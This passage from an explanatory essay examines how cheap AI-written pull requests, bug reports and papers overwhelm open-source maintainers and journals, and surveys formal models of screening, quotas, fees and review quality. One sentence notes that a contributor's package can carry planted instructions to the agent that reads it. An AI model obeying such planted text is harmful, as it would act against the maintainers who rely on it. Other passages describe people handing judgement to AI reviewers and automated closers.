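Zhang and Sun (2026) propose a more elaborate version in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*. The contributor's agent condenses the code, tests and work record into a package that explains what the change is for and what the contributor tried, and the contributor confirms it. If the maintainers accept the idea, the project's own agent writes new code from the package, and the maintainers review that code separately. The package keeps knowledge that a one-line suggestion loses, such as which designs failed.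 But the process adds several steps, and Zhang and Sun think it is probably too heavy for small fixes. They have tried it only in a simulation with seven already merged pull requests, so nobody knows whether it saves maintainers time. A package can also contain planted instructions to the agent that reads it.

A project that stops accepting code can still be flooded, because agents can also write suggestions. Most of the submissions that flooded curl were reports, and tldraw's worst pull requests began with issues that its own AI tool had written badly. GitHub is now developing a cap on open issues.

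### Where new maintainers would come from

The main objection to closing entry is that it removes the usual way of becoming a maintainer. Kling admits that many of Ladybird's developers started by sending patches to projects they cared about, and that this was how maintainers learned whom to trust. Treude and Baltes cite earlier research in which reviews passed on knowledge and maintainers used newcomers' visible work to decide who should get more access. The damage may not show until a closed project's current maintainers leave, which could take years.

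Kling answers that the route had already stopped working, because a patch now reveals much less about its sender. Lamb's exchanges with contributors who paste in chatbot replies support this. This is a reason to distrust patches from strangers in general, but a weaker reason to turn away someone who wants to learn and would gladly answer questions.

Newcomers can also join a project in other ways. Several of OpenClaw's maintainers first made themselves useful through security work, by building a connection to Microsoft Teams, or by answering users' questions in voice chat. Ruiz's arrowheads show how much a newcomer can contribute through design. Schott says that Flue is still working out how to recruit people from its issues and discussions. For those who mainly want recognition, Tindle suggests naming them as co-authors when the project rebuilds their fix.

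These replies cover fairly well how a project might find trustworthy people, but they cover less about how those people would learn to maintain code. That takes practice in changing the code and having someone who knows it explain what is wrong. A project could invite promising reporters to write code, as long as its maintainers keep the time and the habit of inviting them. Zed, a software company, has replaced pull requests with conversations between developers and agents on one of its products. Its founder said "we're not going to strand contributors to prove a point", and the company still accepts pull requests for its main code editor.

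There is no good evidence yet of how much harm closure does. Treude and Baltes plan to compare projects that restricted pull requests with similar ones that didn't. Even a partial closure can affect people it wasn't meant to exclude. The note-taking app Joplin now accepts pull requests only from long-term contributors and closes those from new contributors without review. Someone who had been contributing for a year commented on the announcement, *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, to ask whether they were still allowed to continue.

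## What formal models predict

Most of the limits, filters and closures described so far are less than a year old, so nobody yet knows which will last. Economists and computer scientists have begun to study the question with formal models that specify what senders and receivers want. They then look for an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

Nearly all the models are about academic journals. Their numbers are illustrative, and researchers haven't tested the main predictions on data. The models are still useful for showing what has to be true for a given outcome to happen, which a reader can then check against a software project.

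### When better screening shortens the queue

Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model a journal that receives three kinds of paper. Some are genuine contributions. Others are flawed, such as papers about experiments that nobody ran. The rest are marginal, meaning that they are correct but insignificant. One AI tool removes some of the flawed papers, another may remove some of the marginal ones, and people review whatever is left. If the reviewers can handle μ papers a month, and N genuine papers and Z junk papers reach them, the average time in review is

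T = 1/(μ − N − Z) months

AI therefore shortens review only if μ − N − Z increases. The capacity AI frees and the junk it removes must together exceed any growth in the number of papers that still reach a person.

Suppose a receiver can judge 100 submissions a month and gets 40 good ones. Another 400 people could each generate a junk submission, at costs spread evenly between $0 and $4, and getting it in front of a person is worth $10 to them. An AI screen catches 80% of junk, so each attempt is worth $2 on average. The 200 people whose costs are below $2 each send one, and 40 get through. Submissions wait a day and a half on average.

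If the screen improves to 90%, an attempt is worth only $1, so 100 people send junk, ten get through, and the wait falls to 0.6 days. If people had kept sending as much as before, the wait would have fallen only to 0.75 days. The difference is due to deterrence. If better models then cut everyone's costs to a quarter, all 400 people find it worth sending something, an effect called inducement. Forty get through again, and the wait returns to a day and a half. If 200 more people joined them on the same terms, junk and good work together would use up all the receiver's capacity and the queue would grow without limit.

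Genuine authors in the model dislike waiting, so faster review also attracts good submissions. This alone can't cancel the gain in speed, because the extra authors come only because review is faster. But if the screen also makes the journal more prestigious, enough authors may submit to make the wait longer than before.

Deterrence in this model depends on each sender having one paper to send. In Reshef and Solan's model, spammers could send the same advertisement any number of times, and a better filter could lead them to send more. An agent's owner may have only one submission to make, such as a fix for a particular bug, or may try hundreds of projects to get a merged change for a CV.

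Bichler and Gopal also work out which kind of screening helps more. For each percentage point of junk detected, a tool that removes marginal papers saves more reviewing time than one that removes flawed papers by a factor of

(marginal papers / flawed papers) × (1 + η_m)/(1 + η_f)

where η_m and η_f measure how strongly each kind of sender responds to a change in the chance of getting through. If a receiver gets three marginal submissions for every flawed one, and both kinds of sender respond equally, the factor is three. curl is an extreme case, because almost everything that Anthropic's scanner reported there was real, and checking whether the reports were true would have removed very little.

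This comparison assumes that neither tool rejects a genuine paper. Bichler and Gopal relax that assumption for the tool that removes marginal papers. The queue still gets shorter, but the accepted papers become more trustworthy only if the tool removes a larger share of the junk that reviewers would have accepted than of the good work.

### How junk can drive out good work

Authors value acceptance partly because readers trust the journal. In the same model, that value depends on the share of accepted papers that are genuine. If junk lowers that share, some genuine authors stop submitting, which lowers it further.

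The table scales up the study's numerical example to a journal that could receive 1,000 genuine papers in a period and can review 1,500 in total.

| Junk papers reaching reviewers | Genuine papers in the good equilibrium | Journal collapses if genuine papers fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 970 | 11 |
| 400 | 730 | 65 |
| 680 | 290 | 290 |
| More than 680 | None | Any number |

The journal reaches its tipping point when only 30% of what it accepts is genuine, because the remaining good authors no longer think publishing there is worth the wait. Overload isn't the cause, since the reviewers have 970 papers to read at that point and room for 530 more. The good authors don't come back when the amount of junk falls a little, because by then the journal has no credibility to attract them.

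The example assumes that reviewers accept junk as often as good work. If they never accepted junk, it could still clog the queue, but it wouldn't destroy the journal's reputation. So the danger is greatest where reviewers can't tell good work from junk. It is probably smaller in software than in publishing, because a person whose program keeps crashing wants the fix merged whether or not the merge impresses anyone. OpenClaw's merge badges are closer to a journal's endorsement, and copied pull requests devalued them much as the model describes.

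Screening can do harm if reviewers give too much weight to presentation. Acceptance is worth more at a journal with less junk, so authors work harder at whatever its reviewers like. Bichler and Gopal find that the journal increases research effort only if reviewers' weight on presentation, relative to substance, stays below a threshold, which falls as polish becomes easier to produce. In one example the weight is 0.28 and the threshold 0.5, and authors put more effort into research than they would without the journal, if an AI checked papers for errors and nobody judged their importance (0.86 compared with 0.82). When the difficulty of producing polish falls by a fifth, the weight rises to 0.46, the threshold drops to 0.4, and authors put less effort into research than they would without the journal (0.75 compared with 0.77). This happens only if polish is far easier to produce than research,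 and Bichler and Gopal present it as a possibility, not the usual case.

As the wait grows, the least capable genuine authors leave first, so the average quality of genuine papers can rise while the total amount of good research falls. Editors might not notice this damage, and a maintainer who judges a filter by the quality of merged changes could miss it too.

### Two stable outcomes

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how authors and reviewers adapt to each other. Authors choose between work designed to get accepted and exploratory work, which may contribute more but is harder to recognise. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and shallow assessment based on easily checked signals such as familiarity and presentation. People can use AI for any of these four strategies. Over time, both groups copy whichever strategy is currently more successful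 for their group.

In the study's main example, an author gains 1 from an acceptance and loses 0.1 by producing an acceptance-seeking paper or 0.2 by producing an exploratory one. The table shows each paper's chance of acceptance, with the author's average net gain in brackets.

| | Careful review | Shallow review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-seeking paper | 45% (0.35) | 65% (0.55) |
| Exploratory paper | 65% (0.45) | 45% (0.25) |

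If y is the share of shallow reviews, an acceptance-seeking paper earns 0.35 + 0.2y on average and an exploratory one earns 0.45 − 0.2y. Acceptance-seeking work earns more once y is above 25%, so authors start to switch to it while three-quarters of reviews are still careful.

A reviewer who assesses papers shallowly saves time but gives up the satisfaction of an accurate judgement. The time saved grows with the share of acceptance-seeking authors, x, because they add to the workload. The net gain from shallow review is

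−0.2 + 0.4x

which is positive once x is above 50%.

There are two stable outcomes. In one, all authors explore and all reviews are careful. In the other, all authors seek acceptance and all reviews are shallow. Nobody gains by leaving either one alone, since exploratory work does badly with shallow reviewers and careful review takes too long when everyone is chasing acceptance. Where a community ends up depends on where it starts. If both groups adapt at the same speed, the starting points that divide the two outcomes satisfy

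y(1 − y)³ = (27/16) · x²(1 − x)²

on the curve along which y falls as x rises.

If 30% of a community's authors seek acceptance, the dividing line is at about 45% shallow reviews. A community where 40% of reviews are shallow therefore starts below the line. Seeking acceptance is at first more rewarding than exploratory work, so more authors do it, but reviewers keep moving towards careful assessment because fewer than half of authors seek acceptance. Shallow reviews fall to 25% when about 37% of authors are seeking acceptance. Exploratory work then becomes more rewarding, authors return to it, and the community ends up with careful review.

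Now suppose 50% of reviews are shallow at the start, with the same rules and payoffs. Both groups begin moving in the same directions as before, but 39% of reviews are still shallow when the share of acceptance-seeking authors reaches half. The workload then makes shallow review worthwhile, so reviewers return to it and the community ends up at the other outcome.

Both outcomes accept 65% of papers, so a count of publications wouldn't show any difference. Liu and colleagues suppose that an accepted acceptance-seeking paper has 60% of the scientific value of an accepted exploratory one. The scientific value per submission is then 0.39 in the shallow outcome and 0.65 in the careful one. If acceptance-seeking papers were worth 20% more than exploratory ones, the shallow outcome would be better, at 0.78. So the model doesn't prove that light human review is bad, because the result depends on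 how valuable the accepted papers are.

Agents could change the result by letting people submit more. If acceptance-seeking authors can send two papers for every one that an exploratory author sends, they earn 0.70 even when every review is careful, while exploratory authors earn 0.45. The careful outcome is then no longer stable. In this example, a cap of one submission per author would make it stable again.

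In the example, careful review always returns if more than 75% of papers are guaranteed a careful assessment, or if reviewers receive a reward worth more than 0.2 for careful work. A temporary reward can be enough. If 80% of authors are acceptance-seeking and 80% of reviews are shallow at the start, a reward of 0.3 has to last about 43 units of the model's time for careful review to continue without it. If the reward ends earlier, shallow review returns.

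These predictions depend on a feedback loop in which shallow reviewers favour acceptance-seeking papers, and those papers make careful review more burdensome. There is some evidence for the first part, since Li and colleagues raised AI reviewers' scores by rewriting only the abstract. The second part is more doubtful, because a conference can recruit more reviewers or limit how many papers each one gets. When Liu and colleagues removed the second part from their model, careful review prevailed from both starting points they tried.

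### Why reviewers might stop reading

Unpaid reviewers can also review less. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models researchers who know how good their own work is and an editor who doesn't. The editor can see only how ambitious and extensive a paper is, and uses that to decide how thoroughly reviewers should check it. Reviewers offer less time when an average hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge.

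Ambitious scope is a useful sign of quality as long as weak researchers find it too expensive to imitate. Suppose the more thorough review given to ambitious papers is worth an extra $200 to a weak researcher, and making a paper look that ambitious costs $500. Imitation isn't worthwhile at that price, but it is if AI cuts the cost to $50. The editor could raise the cost back to $200 by demanding four times as much material, but reviewers would then have four times as much to check. Otherwise the editor has to treat strong and weak papers more alike, and more of the reviewers' time goes to weak ones.

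Reviewers establish less in an hour than they used to, and they offer fewer hours. Achim proves that once submissions are easy enough to produce, making them even easier can't increase either the time reviewers give or the amount of knowledge they verify, and may reduce both, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Any decline can level off. If the editor could see quality directly, making submissions easier to produce would never reduce either.

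The recruitment figures that Achim cites do little to support this. In one large submission system, people accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, but the number of invitations more than doubled, so people agreed to at least as many reviews in total. In six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015, long before anyone could generate a paper with AI.

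Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, also considers the possibility that reviewers agree to review and then let AI write the report. The main example sets the reviewer's burden of accepting an invitation at 0.08 and the credit for a convincing report at 0.25. If an AI report is only a fraction γ as convincing as a real one, it earns 0.25γ, so sending one is worthwhile once γ exceeds 0.08/0.25, or 32%.

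Below that level, only the most conscientious people, about one in eight, accept invitations, and they all do the work. Just above it, everyone accepts and seven-eighths of them send AI reports. The editor suddenly has far more reviewers but learns far less from each report. The conscientious reviewers still do the work at this point, so an editor who kept a list of trusted reviewers and invited only them could probably avoid this drop in what each report conveys. As AI reports became more convincing, though, some people on the list would stop doing the work too.

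Hakobyan concludes that editors should accept fewer papers before the threshold, then accept more after it and start trying to detect AI-written reports. Detection makes reviews more informative, which gives authors a reason to polish their papers more, and a higher acceptance rate compensates them for doing so.

That advice wouldn't suit a maintainer facing a flood of submissions, because it assumes that the number of authors is fixed and that the editor must not leave them worse off. When agents write the submissions, a higher chance of acceptance would attract more submissions. The model also assumes that authors use AI only to polish their papers, which is out of date. Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment in which 936 agents produced complete studies with code and data. These studies scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour but lower on novelty and significance.

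### Quotas and fees

A quota makes people choose. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, asks how much a journal gains from this if authors can rank their own papers. Suppose an author has ten papers, with quality spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit two. The average quality of what the author sends is

1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1))

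where K is the quota and M the number of papers available. With ten papers this gives 0.86, compared with 0.5 if the author sent everything. If AI lets the same author write 100 papers of the same average quality, the best two average about 0.99. Under a quota, cheap production can therefore improve what reviewers see without adding to their work.

A fee that produces the same number of submissions does slightly better than a quota if everyone responds to it in the same way. Authors then send every paper with a quality above 0.8, for an average of 0.9, and someone with four excellent papers can send all four. But people differ in how sensitive they are to a fee. If half of the authors are twice as sensitive as the rest, the fee that gives the same total prices the more sensitive half out completely. The other half send everything above 0.6, about four papers each, with an average quality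 of 0.8. In that case a quota does better, and it doesn't exclude anyone.

The argument works if authors can rank their own papers, even if they can't tell how good each one is. Authors are bad at estimating their chances of acceptance. In a survey Lawford cites from a large computer science conference, the median author predicted a 70% chance, and about 25% of papers got in. But authors' rankings of their own papers at ICML predicted later citations better than the review scores did. A person who hasn't read what their agent wrote can't rank it, though they could ask another agent to.

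A quota also doesn't limit how many people submit. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month on 1 October 2026, after monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years to 40,363. About 20,200 people submitting two papers each would still reach that total. The journal *California Management Review* introduced a fee in September because its existing caps hadn't been enough.

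Submission fees are already common at top economics journals. Fourie (2026) found in *The Price of Submission* that 113 of 500 economics journals charged one in July 2026, including 68% of the top 50 but only 2% of the bottom 50. Fees don't necessarily reduce reviewers' total work, because authors send rejected papers to the next journal down. Fourie shows that a fee reduces the total demand for reviews only if authors give up, try fewer journals, or move to journals that ask for fewer reports. The same is probably true of a cap on submissions to a single software project, which may mostly send prolific contributors' work to other projects.

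### Whether AI reviewing prevents a collapse or causes one

Some researchers think peer review will collapse without AI. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by You, Cao and Gurevych, *Preventing the collapse of peer review requires verification-first AI*. In its model, a shortage of checking weakens authors' incentive to get things right.

Achim's model partly supports using AI tools to check submissions. If a tool lets reviewers do the same check in less time, the editor can still do everything that was possible before, with time left over. Each hour of review establishes at least as much as before, so reviewers offer at least as much time. Automated checks of calculations, code or proofs could work this way and leave people to judge whether a paper matters. However, the result assumes that papers take as much effort to produce as before, so checking tools have to improve quickly enough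 to make up for better writing tools.

In Liu and colleagues' example, a tool that reduced the effort of careful review by more than 0.2 would eliminate the shallow outcome, just as the reward for careful work does. In Hakobyan's model, AI has the opposite effect because it makes a worthless report look convincing.

These results are consistent with each other, because AI helps if it mainly makes checking easier and does harm if it mainly makes it easier to appear to have checked. The same chatbot can have either effect, so much depends on how the receiver sets it up. AAAI's trial, which kept all the human reviewers, is close to the helpful case, and the ICML reviewers who broke their promise not to use AI are close to the harmful one. A ban aimed at such reviewers may also stop careful ones from using tools that would save them time.

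### Where a flood could settle

Taken together, the models and the earlier cost arithmetic suggest five states in which a receiver could come to rest.

Under **open entry with strong filters**, anyone can submit, and software rejects most submissions. This lasts if so little junk gets through that most people who send it lose more than they gain, if the receiver can handle the rest, and if mistakes do little harm. Email is the clearest case, though it also relies on checks of the sender. Wikipedia handles vandalism similarly, with thousands of volunteers to catch what the bot ClueBot NG misses. The arrangement breaks down when submissions improve, as curl's security reports did.

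**Capped or priced entry** suits a receiver whose queue is mostly decent work. The number of senders multiplied by the cap has to stay within what people can read, and it must be hard for one sender to pose as several. This approach works better if senders know which of their submissions are best. arXiv and curl have both chosen caps, but only this autumn. DataFusion's backlog has kept growing despite its cap. Priced entry exists at journals but is rare in open source.

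**Closed entry.** The models assume that the receiver stays open to submissions, so the condition for closing has to be worked out from the costs. Reading strangers' code is worthwhile if g·B is greater than r, where g is the share of submissions worth having, B is what a good one saves the project, and r is the cost of judging one. If judging costs $30 and one submission in ten is good, a good one has to save the project more than $300. Agents reduce B as well as flooding the queue. In the earlier example, maintainers who like an idea can get the code from their own agent for $17, including the time to check it, so a stranger's finished code saves them at most $17. Since judging it costs $30, it wouldn't be worth reading even if a perfect filter let through only good submissions.

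tldraw's reasons for closing come close to this calculation, while Ladybird's have more to do with trust. Closure is likely to last once a project has chosen it, because a single project gains little by reopening while strangers' code stays cheap to imitate. But g·B leaves out the future maintainers whom a project never meets, so a project that relies on the formula alone will close too readily.

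Machines end up settling most matters when people stop reading because the time they save is worth more to them than the accuracy they lose. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. If Lamb is right that DataFusion's maintainers increasingly approve whatever an agent has approved, they are moving towards the shallow outcome that Liu and colleagues describe. OpenClaw has deliberately gone furthest in this direction by letting ClawSweeper close items without a person involved.

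This state is good when automatic checks measure what the receiver cares about, and bad when they measure presentation, as the abstract-rewriting experiments suggest they partly do in peer review. If a program can confirm that a bug no longer occurs, for example, a human reader adds little. Most code falls in between, because tests can show that a change works but not that the project should have it.

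**Withdrawal by receivers.** People stop judging submissions when they could achieve more by spending the time on something else. In Achim's model, reviewers cut back but never stop altogether, much as people increasingly refuse journals' invitations to review. Jazzband announced that it would close, while curl took a month's break from security reports. The break doesn't fit the model well, because the reports had become more accurate. But most were also less serious, so each hour spent assessing them may have done less for users than before.

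A receiver can be in several of these states at once. curl, for example, caps pull requests but takes bug reports from anyone. Submissions that a closed or capped project turns away may go to an open one, so each closure could make it harder for other projects to stay open. However, none of these models includes a network of projects, and nobody has measured how many submissions move this way.
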